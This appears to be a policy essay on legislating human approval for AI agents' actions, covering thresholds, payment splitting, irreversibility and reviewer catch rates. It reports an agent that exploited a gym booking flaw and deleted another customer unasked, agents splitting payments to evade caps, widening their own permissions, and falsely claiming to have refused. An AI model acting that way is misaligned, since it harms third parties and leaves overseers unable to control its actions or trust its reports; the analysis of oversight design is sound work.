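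Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, shows how such a list works in practice. Tencent's own engineers use it to write, test and deploy code. In the case study that IMDA published, the default rules depend on the kind of tool:

| Action | Default rule |
|---|---|
| Read a file or list a directory | No approval |
| Edit a file | Approval, valid for that session |
| Run a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer) | Approval, permanent for that project or command |
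| Make a network request | Approval |
| Use an external tool | Rules that allow, ask or deny, with an extra check when a new server first connects |

Agents usually push code with a shell command. Suppose an engineer approves that command while the repository is private, and a colleague makes the repository public a month later. Under the rules as Tencent describes them, the old approval still seems to cover later pushes, even though each one now publishes the company's code.

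Tencent monitors commands that users have already approved. If an engineer has allowed a command that fetches a page of documentation, and the agent later adds an instruction that writes an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can ask for approval again. That may not help with the repository, because the text of the push command hasn't changed, only a setting on another machine. A legal list would therefore have to describe the result ("makes code public") and require the operator to check the setting each time.

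### Numerical thresholds

SB 53 uses numerical thresholds to define the catastrophic risks that large developers must assess and manage. An incident of that size counts only if the model gave expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight. A threshold for approving an agent's everyday actions would have to be far lower, for example $500 for a payment.

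Software can apply a $500 limit, and the operator and the regulator will get the same answer. No other method does as well on California's test. But only one of the four actions, the keyboard purchase, has a price. The drafter could count recipients for the email, but there is no obvious unit for a code push or a permission change.

Actions that involve the same amount of money or number of emails can also be very different. An agent can spend $40 on a keyboard or on a web address that imitates a bank's. It could use 5,000 emails to send a newsletter or to tell customers that the company is closing their accounts.

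Thresholds are partly the product of bargaining. An earlier version of SB 53 required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to a California Assembly analysis of that version. In the Assembly analysis of the final bill, the figure was 50. Neither number measures where catastrophe begins. That is acceptable because a law often has to draw a line somewhere, but it makes the threshold easy for opponents to attack whenever it proves inconvenient.

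Inflation lowers the real value of a fixed sum. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, a figure that dates from 1970. Roland (2026) reported in *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* that members of Congress wanted the Treasury to raise it. Treasury officials may do so, but they had left the change out of a related proposal. The U.S. Senate's *STREAMLINE Act* (2025), a bill from nine senators, would require an update.

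California only partly planned for this problem. The annual review in SB 53 covers the definitions of a frontier model and its developers, but not the figures of 50 people and $1 billion. The legislature can also ignore the review's recommendations.

### Effects on people

M-25-21 applies to the US government's own use of AI. It treats an AI use as high-impact when the output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include civil rights and privacy; access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment or critical government services; health and safety; critical infrastructure; and strategic assets such as high-value property and sensitive government information.

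This method catches serious actions that cost nothing. When an agent cancels a family's application for public housing, the cancellation moves no money and contacts nobody, so a payment limit or a count of recipients would miss it. The method also separates the newsletter from the account closures. It would stop a code push that exposed customers' home addresses but allow one that fixed a spelling mistake.

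It handles changes to permissions badly. An agent that gives itself access to the payroll folder has not yet affected anyone's pay or privacy, but it has made later harm possible. Requiring approval at that later step may not prevent the harm if the agent has also given itself the right to skip approval.

M-25-21 makes its definition easier to use by listing purposes that the government presumes to be high-impact. These include moving robots or vehicles that could seriously injure people, screening job applicants, and deciding who receives benefits. An agency can rebut the presumption, but an official must explain the reasons in writing to the agency's chief AI officer. The agency must also publish a summary of each such decision, as far as law and government policy allow. A legislator could similarly list the obvious cases for agents, let operators rebut the presumption, and require them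 to do so publicly.

The words "principal basis" would cause problems in an approval law. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) gives the Office of Personnel Management's interpretation for agencies that hire staff. If an official independently reviews the applicant's documents and decides on that evidence, the AI's summary is generally not a principal basis, and the use is generally not high-impact. If officials in practice ratify what the AI produces, the use is high-impact. Kupor describes the inquiry as "functional, not formal", so a signature alone does not change the classification.

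The "principal basis" test makes sense in M-25-21, where a high-impact label leads to testing, impact assessments and other safeguards. It would be circular in a law that used the label to decide whether a person must approve an action, because a careful approval would take the action out of the category that required approval. The operator would also need to know how well someone would review the action before knowing whether review was required. A drafter can borrow the memo's list of effects but should leave out "principal basis".

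### General standards and delegation

A judge can apply a standard such as "serious harm" to a tool that nobody had imagined when the law passed, and an operator cannot escape it by giving a dangerous function a new name. But operators who want to obey the standard can't always tell which actions it covers. One honest company could require approval for an email to 5,000 customers while another sent the same email without it, and neither would know which was right until a regulator or court decided.

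Guidance can reduce the guesswork, but agencies need a lot of it. Kupor's memo takes more than ten pages to apply one definition to hiring, with a table of common uses and the conditions for each. It gives the personnel office's views, not official rulings from the Office of Management and Budget, and each agency still has to decide for itself. The government also has long experience with hiring, while nobody has comparable experience with agents that change their own permissions.

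An operator also has to translate a general standard into a list or a number before a program can apply it, or else leave the judgment to a model. A program can check whether a payment exceeds $500 or a repository is public, but a tool call has no field that records whether an action is "serious". If the law doesn't specify how to translate the standard, the operator in effect makes the rule, and a court reviews it after the harm has occurred.

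NIST's control explicitly leaves the choice of actions to the organisation. It calls for two-person approval of "organization-defined privileged commands and/or other organization-defined actions". The operator knows things that a legislator does not, such as whether a repository is public and what it contains. Tencent uses that knowledge in CodeBuddy, where a project for internal documentation may allow routine edits without approval, while a project with access to passwords, sensitive data or live systems warrants stricter settings.

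If a law left this blank for operators to fill in, though, an operator could write only "deleting the main database" and comply in full. Lawmakers could prevent this by naming some actions themselves and letting operators only add to them. They could also leave the list to a regulator, which can amend it faster than a legislature can. But a regulator might still let the list go out of date, as the Treasury has had decades to raise the $10,000 cash threshold and has not.

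### How an agent can split one action into many

Suppose the law requires approval for any payment above $500, and an agent has to pay a contractor $14,700. The agent would need approval to send the money as a single payment, but it could send thirty payments of $490 without approval.

An agent may split a large action into smaller ones that don't need approval, even if nobody intended it to. If its task is to get a contractor paid and the large payment is still awaiting approval, it may find that smaller payments go through. It could just as easily send 5,000 emails in fifty batches of 100. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes actions that are "individually safe but collectively dangerous" and includes budget caps among the limits that developers should place around an agent.

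A cumulative cap, like the one in European payment law, can stop splitting, but its effect depends heavily on how it counts. In this example the agent makes one $490 payment a day for 30 days, and a person approves every request:

| Rule, in addition to the $500 limit | Payments that need approval | Money that moves without approval |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 0 | $14,700 |
| $1,000 a day | 0 | $14,700 |
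| $1,000 in total, starting again from zero after each approval | 10 | $9,800 |
| $1,000 of unapproved payments in any seven days | 20 | $4,900 |

The daily cap has no effect because the agent never pays more than $490 in a day. Under the cap that restarts, every third payment needs approval. Under the seven-day cap, two payments a week go through and the rest stop.

Both caps that work produce their first approval request at the third payment, when only $980 has gone, and that timing matters more than the totals. A reviewer who refuses at that point prevents the remaining loss. But the third payment, of $490, looks as harmless as the first two, so the screen has to show the earlier payments and the running total as well.

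The law must also specify which payments count together. If each agent has a separate cap, an operator could stay under it by splitting a purchase among thirty agents that each make one payment. If one cap covers everything a large company's agents buy, ordinary orders will reach $1,000 within minutes. A workable rule probably has to add up payments that go to the same payee or serve the same task.

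### How US law treats split cash transactions

US law on cash reports has dealt with split transactions for decades, and it uses two rules. One is a mechanical rule in the *Aggregation* section of the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. It requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in a business day. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that administers the reports, gives the example of someone who deposits $5,000 in a personal account and $6,000 in an employer's account on the same day. The bank must count this as $11,000 and report it.

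The daily count has the same weakness as the daily cap in the table. A customer who deposits $9,900 on each of several days never triggers a report. The other rule therefore makes it a crime to structure transactions, which means arranging them to evade the report. FinCEN explains that deposits like these are not added together because they fall on different days, but they still count as structuring if the customer makes them to evade the report.

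The offence can involve any sum, at one or more banks and on one or more days, according to FFIEC's *Appendix G*, from the manual that US bank examiners use. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* sets a maximum of five years in prison, or ten if the person either breaks another federal law at the same time or structures as part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in 12 months.

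Whether someone has split a transaction to avoid a threshold depends on their purpose. FFIEC tells banks not to assume structuring when a customer deposits $9,900 on Monday and another $9,900 on Wednesday. The customer may be a shop that takes in that much cash. Similarly, thirty payments of $490 could be for thirty real invoices.

An offence modelled on structuring depends on purpose, which is hard to apply to an agent. If a manager tells the agent to keep every payment below $500 so that nobody has to approve it, the offence would cover that instruction. If the agent finds the same method itself while trying to finish its task, no person meant to evade anything. Lawmakers should therefore pair the offence with a cumulative cap, which applies whatever the reason for the small payments.

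Operators might also say they did not know what their agents were doing. The rule for casinos, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Aggregation*, treats a casino as knowing about related cash transactions if an employee knows of them, including from examining the casino's books and logs. An agent's operator usually has a log of every tool call, so a law could go further and treat the operator as knowing whatever the log contains, even if no one has read it.

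### Who decides at run time whether an action needs approval?

However good the definition, something has to compare each tool call with it in the moment before the call runs.

The agent itself could decide which actions are high-impact if its developer instructed it to ask before taking one. The Australian Signals Directorate and OWASP advise against this on security grounds, and it would also make the requirement harder to enforce. If an agent sent a harmful email without asking, a regulator would have to establish why the model had treated the message as routine. IMDA warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain what it did, and the same model may answer differently if run again. The regulator could show harm but would struggle to show which rule the operator had broken.

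A fixed rule is much easier to enforce. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company that IMDA uses as a case study, runs its payroll through an agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that lists the employee records the agent may use, limits expense claims, and caps the consolidated bank transfer at base salaries plus a margin. A sealed part of the hardware checks every action against the credential, blocks any that fall outside it, and records the attempt in a log that nobody can alter.

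Terminal 3 blocks such actions outright, while an approval law would send some of them to a person. Either way, a regulator could read the rule before anything went wrong and spot a missing required trigger. It could also run last month's log through the rule to check that the software had stopped the right actions. But a fixed rule cannot distinguish an email containing a harmless greeting from one containing a secret formula.

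A separate model can read the email. IMDA prefers fixed rules for higher-risk actions, but accepts that model-based safeguards can work best where nobody can define the risk in advance. Because such a model will miss some cases, the regulator would have to prove that the operator failed to take reasonable care in choosing and testing it, rather than that the operator failed to apply the rule to this email. The regulator would need test results and the exact version of the model that was running that day.

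Huang and Zhou propose an order of checks that limits the damage from errors. The software first applies rules that forbid certain actions absolutely, then rules that automatically allow low-risk actions, and sends everything else to a person. Huang and Zhou sort actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. They warn that the gate blocks safe actions if the categories are too coarse, and that the classifier becomes a burden to maintain if they are too fine.

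A separate model fits into this order if it can only add requests for approval. Tencent's monitor does this when it requires new approval for a command that the user has already allowed. If the monitor misses a suspicious command, the fixed rules still apply. A law could let operators use any model that can only add requests, because the model's mistakes could not remove an approval that the law required.

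### A model clause

A short rule could combine the methods, with each one covering the actions it suits:

1. An operator must not let an AI agent carry out a high-impact action until a person with authority to refuse has approved that action.
2. An action is high-impact if it:
   - pays more than $500, or brings unapproved payments to the same payee or for the same task above $1,000 in any seven days
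   - sends substantially the same message to more than 500 people outside the organisation in any seven days
   - makes non-public information available to the public
   - deletes data that the operator cannot restore
   - widens an agent's permissions, or changes its logs or the rules on approval
   - significantly affects a person's health, safety, legal rights, or access to housing, credit, insurance, employment or public services.
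3. The totals include the actions of all the operator's agents.
4. Before using an agent, the operator must record which of its functions can have the effects on people listed in paragraph 2, and give reasons. Any function that the operator has not assessed needs approval.
5. Software that no agent can alter must apply these rules. A separate model may add to the actions that need approval but may not remove any.
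6. Nobody may divide an action in order to avoid approval.
7. The regulator must review the amounts every year and publish its reasons for changing or keeping them.
8. An automatic safety measure may act without approval if waiting would defeat its purpose.

The last paragraph follows M-25-21, which recognises that a safety mechanism may have to act before anyone could practicably approve the action. NIST raises a similar concern about two-person approval in emergencies.

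Under this clause, the agent can buy the keyboard and push code to a private repository without approval. It needs approval to push new code to a public repository, email the 5,000 customers or give itself access to the payroll folder. It can make the first two of the thirty payments but needs approval for the third, which would bring the total to $1,470.

The clause would still require approval for many harmless actions. An agent that maintains open-source software publishes code all day, and every change would need approval, as would a routine newsletter to 501 subscribers. These requests use up reviewers' time, and the operator has no way to argue that they are unnecessary. Written, published exceptions like those in M-25-21 could solve this, but the regulator would have to read them.

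It also lets some harmful actions through. An agent could buy the $40 web address that imitates a bank's, or upload a password to a private repository that a colleague later makes public. It could also pay thirty fraudulent suppliers $490 each without exceeding any limit on total spending, if each payment served a different task.

The purchasing assistant from the earlier examples could still send its employer's price list to a competitor. The email would go to one person, involve no payment and affect nobody's rights. Adding "discloses confidential information" to the clause would cover the email, but most companies do not label every confidential file. A fixed rule would therefore miss many of them, and the operator would have to rely on a model to recognise a price list.

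Some harms come from a combination of different kinds of action, which can't be added together because they have no common unit. For example, the assistant might subscribe the company to a $40 email service and turn on automatic forwarding to it. Neither step reaches a limit in the clause, but the outside service would then receive every message, including the price list, without the assistant having to send anything.

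## When does an action count as irreversible?

Approval matters most before an irreversible action, but "irreversible" has several meanings. A strict reading covers little of what an office agent does, because a supplier can return money and an employee can rewrite a document, while a loose reading covers nearly everything. Singapore's framework is closer to the loose reading and gives payments as an example. A workable starting point for a rule on AI agents is to count an action as irreversible if nobody can undo its effects with acceptable expense and effort within the time that matters.

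### Four senses of the word

In the strictest sense, an action is irreversible when it is technically impossible to undo, however much money is spent. Overwriting the only copy of a file is an example.

Other actions can be undone, but doing so would be too expensive. A company that loses its customer records could retype them from paper invoices, but it would probably start again with whatever information it had left.

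How easily an action can be reversed sometimes depends on how much time has passed. *From Interaction to Impact* (Zhang, Schoop et al., 2024), a study of phone apps by researchers at Apple and the University of Washington, gives the example of a message that the sender can retract only within two minutes. Similarly, a buyer can cancel an online order before it ships but has to send the goods back afterwards.

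People can reverse an action legally without undoing its effects. A bank can refund a mistaken payment, but the customer's rent payment may already have bounced. An employer can retract a message that revealed a worker's illness, but the worker's colleagues will still know about it.

The same action can be irreversible in several of these senses:

| Action | Technically impossible to undo | Too costly to undo | Possible only for a time | Undone in law, not in fact |
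|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a file that has a backup | No, if the backup is complete | If the restore takes a whole system offline | Until the backup expires | Seldom |
| Deleting a file that has no backup | Once new data overwrites it | If specialists must recover it | Until new data overwrites it | Damages pay for the loss, but the file is gone |
| Bank transfer | No, the recipient can send it back | If a lawsuit costs more than the sum | Until the bank receives or executes the order | A refund does not cure a missed deadline |
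| Sent email | Once someone has read it | If thousands of people must delete it | During a short sending delay | A retraction leaves the reader informed |
| Published data | Once strangers have copied it | If lawyers must pursue each copy | Until the first download | A court can order removal, but copies remain |
| Signed contract | No, the parties can cancel it | If the other side wants heavy compensation | During a cooling-off period | Cancellation does not bring back a rival offer |

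Most of these entries depend on facts that a tool call does not contain. For example, the command to delete a file is the same whether or not a backup exists.

Researchers also disagree about individual actions. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) classes a sent email as "compensable" because the sender can send a correction. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) classes any content deliberately delivered to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message. Each view fits some emails. A correction fixes a wrong delivery date, but it does not retrieve a price list from a competitor. A rule should therefore depend on what a message discloses, not only on whether an agent sent it.

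Waghmare and Sufi also set out three conditions for restoring something exactly: someone recorded the earlier state in full, whoever restores it already has the authority to do so without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. The second condition is easy to overlook, and it decided a widely reported case in August 2026.

### The gym waiting list

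*AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026) describes how Andrew, an employee of an Australian AI company, asked an AI agent to book him into a popular gym class. The agent, OpenClaw running on Anthropic's model Claude, found a flaw in the gym's software and used it to book classes months earlier than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without Andrew asking it to.

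An AI agent in Australia removed a customer who was ahead of its user, Andrew, in the queue for a sports class, according to *Avustralya'da yapay zeka, kullanıcısını spor dersine kaydetmek için başka birini listeden sildi* (Demir, 2026), a report by Turkey's Anadolu Agency. The agent said it had removed the customer to test its own abilities and told Andrew that it could not put the person back. In a notice published a day after the first news report, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) described the removal as one "that the agent was unable to reverse".

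All of these accounts are based on one report by the broadcaster ABC, and the claim that the agent could not restore the entry seems to come from the agent's own statement. The gym's staff could presumably have restored it if they had known in time, but neither Andrew nor his agent had a proper way to do so.

One person lost a place in a queue for an exercise class, which is a very small harm. A threshold based on money, injury or legal rights would not cover it, nor would a test limited to "severe" results. The model clause in the previous section would have required approval, because it covers deleting data "that the operator cannot restore", and Andrew could not restore the gym's record. This works only because reversibility is judged from the operator's position. If the clause had said "that nobody can restore", an operator could argue that the gym was able to fix the list.

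ASD recommends that a person review and approve an agent's actions, particularly when the agent may deal with other companies' services or other users. In those cases, the operator is least likely to have the authority to repair a mistake.

### Irreversible commitments in environmental law

The US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to write a detailed statement before taking major actions that significantly affect the environment. Under the current text, as reproduced by the US Department of Energy (2025), the statement must describe, among other things, "any irreversible and irretrievable commitments of Federal resources".

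The US Forest Service's handbook has long used "irreversible" for a permanent loss of future options, such as mining out a mineral deposit, and "irretrievable" for production lost while land is put to another use. If a forest becomes a ski area for twenty years, the timber that would have grown there is irretrievable, but the decision is reversible because trees can grow there again. Similarly, an agent that takes a shop's website offline for a day makes a reversible change, but the lost sales are irretrievable.

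Courts have used the phrase to decide when an agency must complete its review. In *Sierra Club v. Peterson* (1983), the government had issued oil and gas leases in a national forest and planned to study the effects when companies applied to drill. In some of the leases, it had not kept the right to forbid all drilling. The federal appeals court in Washington held that the commitment occurred when the government issued those leases, because afterwards it could regulate the damage but not refuse to allow it.

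A rule on agents could borrow this test directly and require human approval before the operator loses the power to say no, which may be well before any harm occurs. For example, if a purchasing agent is about to sign a contract that lets a supplier ship and invoice automatically every month, a person would need to approve the contract before the agent signs it, because by the first invoice it would be too late to refuse.

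Until Congress amended NEPA in 2023, the act referred to commitments of "resources" in general, according to the notes from GovInfo, the US government's publishing service. The new text covers only "Federal resources". A rule on agents that similarly counted only the operator's own losses would ignore the gym customer. NEPA also requires agencies only to study and disclose, so an agency that has described a permanent loss may still go ahead with the action that causes it.

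### Irreparable harm and injunctions

A court sometimes has to stop an action before it has decided who is right. In the United States, someone who wants this kind of order, called a preliminary injunction, must show that they are likely to win, that they are likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardship favours them, and that the order would be in the public interest. The Supreme Court set out this test in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008) and rejected a lower standard that required only a possibility of irreparable harm.

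"Irreparable" roughly means that money paid later would not make up for the harm. In *Sampson v. Murray* (1974), the Supreme Court refused to treat a government employee's temporary loss of income as irreparable, because she could recover back pay if she won. Courts are much more willing to treat the disclosure of a trade secret as irreparable.

For agents, the irreparable harm test would shift approval from ordinary payments towards disclosures, which is probably better than a list that treats them alike. It would not cover the gym case, since a free class would adequately compensate the customer. Courts also apply the test using evidence and argument from both sides, which an agent's software cannot gather before each tool call. Legislators could still use irreparable harm to decide which kinds of action go on a list.

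### The moment a payment becomes final

Payment law deliberately makes some actions irreversible. A supplier will release goods in return for a payment only if the buyer cannot withdraw the payment an hour later, and banks need to know that a payment between them will stand even if one of them fails.

The EU's Settlement Finality Directive of 1998 requires the rules of each payment system it covers to set a moment after which nobody in the system can revoke a transfer order. Under PSD2, bank customers generally cannot revoke a payment order once their bank has received it. US law on wire transfers lets the sender cancel an order if the request gives the bank a reasonable chance to act before it accepts the order. After acceptance, the sender generally needs the bank's agreement.

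After a payment becomes final, a payer who sent the money by mistake may still have a claim against the recipient. The transfer stands, but a court can order the recipient to repay the debt. This claim is of little use if the recipient was a fraudster whose account is empty.

This precedent identifies the moment an action becomes final, so a rule can require approval before that moment and software can tell whether an action falls before or after it. The other actions in the table have no such legal moment, although a drafter could create one, for example by treating an email as final when it leaves the company's server. Finality can also arrive quickly. An instant euro payment must reach the recipient's account within ten seconds, which leaves no useful time to reconsider.

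### Option value

Economists were the first to work out why an irreversible action needs a stronger justification than a reversible one. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of wild land now or wait. Someone who waits can still develop the land next year, after learning more about its value, but development can't be undone.

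Their reasoning also applies to an agent that proposes to delete an old archive. Storage costs $1,000 a year for two more years. There is a 10 percent chance that, at the end of the first year, the company will learn that it needs the archive for a lawsuit, in which case keeping it for the second year is worth $12,000. Ignoring interest, the expected values are:

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
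|---|---|---|
| Delete now | No cost and no benefit | $0 |
| Commit to keeping it for two years | −$2,000 + 10% × $12,000 | −$800 |
| Keep it for one year, then decide | −$1,000 + 10% × ($12,000 − $1,000) | $100 |

If the agent compares only deletion with permanent storage, deletion is $800 better. But waiting is the best choice, because the company will probably learn that it can delete the archive and save the second year's cost. The $900 difference between the last two rows is the value of being able to decide later with better information, which Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value. This value exists even for a company that does not mind risk.

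Waiting is worthwhile here only because the company might learn more about the lawsuit. If it couldn't, the agent should delete the archive today and save the storage fees. Likewise, a pause for human approval has option value only if the reviewer knows or can find out something that the agent does not.

### Counting lost possibilities

Computer scientists have tried to build a similar concern into an agent's objective. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues measure how many possible states of the world an action puts out of reach. They study agents that learn to maximise a numerical reward.

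Suppose an agent can publish a private report. The report could end up in any of five states, and publishing rules out two of them:

| State | Reachable if the agent waits | Reachable after publishing | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private draft | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Private archive | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Published | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Published with corrections | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Published, then taken down | 1 | 1 | 0 |

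For each state, the measure subtracts reachability after the action from reachability if the agent does nothing, and counts any gain as zero. The penalty is the average across the five states, which is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 0.4. Taking the report down does not lower the penalty, because a report that strangers have read is in a different state from one that was always private.

A more refined version also counts effort. It multiplies reachability by a discount, say 0.9, for each step needed to reach a state. If the agent waits, the draft scores 1 because the report is already in that state, and the archive scores 0.9 because it is one step away. After publication, both scores fall to zero. The other three states become easier to reach, so they add nothing to the penalty, which is (1 + 0.9) / 5 = 0.38. Discounting also gives a small penalty to an action that the agent can undo only in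 many steps, which covers part of the "too costly" sense of irreversibility.

Simpler measures work badly. One depends only on whether the agent can return to the state it would otherwise have been in, and assigns the maximum penalty of 1 to any permanent change. An agent that has already broken one vase then gets no further penalty for breaking ninety-nine more.

An agent that compares the world with its starting state has a reason to prevent changes that have nothing to do with it. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test environments, such an agent takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to keep a customer from eating it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare each action with doing nothing at that step. A legal definition can use the same comparison to identify the changes caused by the agent's action.

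*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) measures how an action changes the agent's ability to achieve goals, instead of its ability to reach states. The method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra goals and measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve each one. The agent's new reward is the task reward minus λ × (penalty / scale), where the penalty is the total change across the extra goals, the scale is the agent's total ability to achieve them if it does nothing, and λ sets how cautious the agent is.

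In the example, each of five extra goals is worth 1 if the report ends up in one particular state. Publishing reduces the value of two of them from 1 to 0, so the penalty is 2, the scale is 5 and the ratio is again 0.4. If the reward for publishing is 1 and λ is 0.67, the default used by Turner and colleagues, the agent receives 1 − 0.67 × 0.4 = 0.73 and still publishes. It would do nothing only if λ were above 2.5.

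Relative reachability ignores gains in an agent's abilities, but attainable utility preservation penalises them as much as losses. Turner and colleagues penalised gains because an agent that avoids being switched off becomes better able to achieve most goals and harder to correct. An agent that gives itself access to the payroll folder also gains an ability. It removes no possibilities, so a rule that covers only irreversible actions would probably overlook it.

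Neither formula could serve as a legal test. Both groups tested theirs in small grid worlds, where a program can learn which states are reachable, but nobody can list the possible states of a company. Relative reachability also gives every state equal weight, so losing access to two trivial states counts as much as losing access to two important ones. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends Turner and colleagues' method to other kinds of score and adjusts λ during use to limit the long-run rate of bad outcomes. A low average rate helps with frequent small errors but gives little protection against a single permanent one.

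### Can anyone judge reversibility in advance?

People find it hard to judge whether an action is reversible. Zhang and colleagues asked trained annotators to sort recorded actions in phone apps into five kinds of reversibility. The first two annotators agreed on reversibility only 55.5 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent when they rated the overall impact of the same kind of action. The impact scale had only three levels, which makes agreement easier, but the gap is still large. The models they tested, including GPT-4, matched the final human label between 47 and 67 percent of the time. Those models are now old, but a better model cannot score much higher on labels that people dispute.

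Waghmare and Sufi labelled tools instead of individual actions, using AI assistance to sort 536 tools into five classes, from no effect to irreversible. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 148, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. The reviewed ratings matched the draft labels for only 75 tools, and 67 of the other 73 moved to a class for effects that are harder to undo. The review was not an independent test, but it suggests that two careful operators would often classify the same tools differently on a legal form.

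A single label for "close tab", whether reversible or irreversible, can't be right in every case. In experiments, reopening a closed tab restored unsaved text in a simple form in the Chromium and Firefox browsers tested, but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a richer editor was lost in all three.

Software can also check whether an action is reversible by searching for a way to undo it each time. For *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) listed by hand which tools reverse which others in three customer-service settings. Before an agent changes anything, their software searches for a sequence of steps that would undo the change and scores each step from 0 to 1. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the software blocks the change if that score is below 0.8. Task scores improved in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and setting, and stronger agents often did worse. These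 results suggest that blocking actions based on irreversibility alone stops a lot of legitimate work, but they don't show how the software would perform if it sent those actions to a person for approval.

An agent that can judge an action correctly may still not act on that judgment. In *SEAM*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave agents ordinary office tasks in which the final confirmation would cause harm. In one, a colleague asks for a spa booking for a woman who, according to her client record, is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. Another page lists the tub's temperature as 40 °C. General-purpose open-weight and flagship models from several companies completed such bookings in 17.5 to 91.6 percent of runs, although they recognised the danger when asked about the same pages. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI did so in at most 3.6 percent of runs, but most of those configurations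 also left much of the harmless work undone.

An agent's claim that it held back from an action is unreliable. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes agents that take an irreversible action and then claim to have refused. An operator should therefore check the log of tool calls before trusting an agent's claim that nothing irreversible has happened.

### Making actions reversible instead

An operator can avoid the need for some approvals by changing what the agent's tools do. Zhai and colleagues argue that better planning cannot undo the consequences of a permanent action once an agent has taken it. Their remedy is to redesign tools so that they can reverse their effects or leave the permanent step until last.

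Several common methods let people undo an action or stop it before it takes effect. An email program can save a message as a draft or briefly delay sending it; Gmail allows a delay of up to 30 seconds. A file system can move deleted files to a recycle bin or take a snapshot, which is a saved copy of its contents at that moment. A bank can hold a transfer. Since October 2024, UK rules have let payment providers delay a payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud.

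These methods let people attend only to the mistakes, but they work only if someone notices the mistake in time. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, tested requests such as cancelling a flight reservation for a named customer when two reservations matched the name. When they told 13 agents that the action was reversible and gave them a tool to undo it, agents that had previously held back acted more often. Of the 12 that acted, 11 told the user about the doubt in at most half of the runs in which they acted. If a law accepts an undo window in place of approval, separate software should notify the person, because the agent may not.

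Restoring a snapshot can also destroy other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi let an agent edit a file, had a second writer change it afterwards, and then restored the saved copy. The second writer's work disappeared in all eight tests. A merge, which compares the versions, kept that work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When both edits changed the same line, the merge stopped and left the conflict unresolved. Rollback is harder still when several agents act at once, because undoing one agent's work may require changes to another's, as *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out.

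Snapshots may eliminate fewer approval requests than their supporters expect. When Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 ordinary agent runs through their approval policy, snapshots reduced requests from 1,904 to 1,903. Most of the runs came from tests of customer service and office work, where few actions are private file edits, so snapshots would probably help more with coding agents.

Software that undoes actions automatically also needs a safe default. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes a system that, after an error, looks for an action to reverse each tool call. If it finds none, it assumes the tool had no side effects. That assumption is dangerous for a sent email, which has no reversing action because its effect is permanent. Waghmare and Sufi's software treats any unrecognised call as irreversible, which is the better model for a legal rule.

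Restoring a snapshot cannot make a reader forget a price list or give back the hours a stranger spent travelling to a cancelled appointment. A delay gives people time to stop such an action, but if nobody objects to an email within a 30-second delay, it is as permanent as one sent immediately.

A rule could let an operator treat an action as reversible only if:

- the operator has saved the complete earlier state and has tested restoring it
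- the operator can restore it without anyone else's permission or help
- restoring it would not erase later work by other people
- software that the agent cannot alter tells a person what happened while there is still time to act
- nobody outside the organisation will see, receive or rely on the result before that time runs out.

Deleting a file that has a tested backup would usually count as reversible. Removing a stranger from a gym's waiting list would not, and neither would sending any email to an outsider, even a two-line reply confirming a delivery date. A law that required approval for every irreversible action would overwhelm reviewers with such replies. Irreversibility works better as a reason to lower the other thresholds for approval, such as the number of records affected or the size of the loss. A company might let its agent change a thousand of its own restorable records unsupervised,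 but require approval before the agent permanently takes something from even one outsider, however small the loss.

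## Do people catch dangerous actions when asked to approve them?

Requiring approval before an agent deletes a stranger's booking protects the stranger only if the reviewer refuses. In an experiment that the AI company Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among a coding agent's routine requests, and 910 approved it. Their catch rate, the share of dangerous requests that reviewers refuse, was 13.6 percent. People have done far better in at least one other experiment, so legislators need to know what made the difference.

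### One dangerous command among routine ones

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a coding study for which a research vendor recruited professional testers. The testers worked in an environment built for the study rather than on their own projects. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour was of interest.

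Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. The command could not run because only the text on the screen had changed.

Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, its automated reviewer, which is a separate AI model that allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of a person. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that it allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction:

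| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
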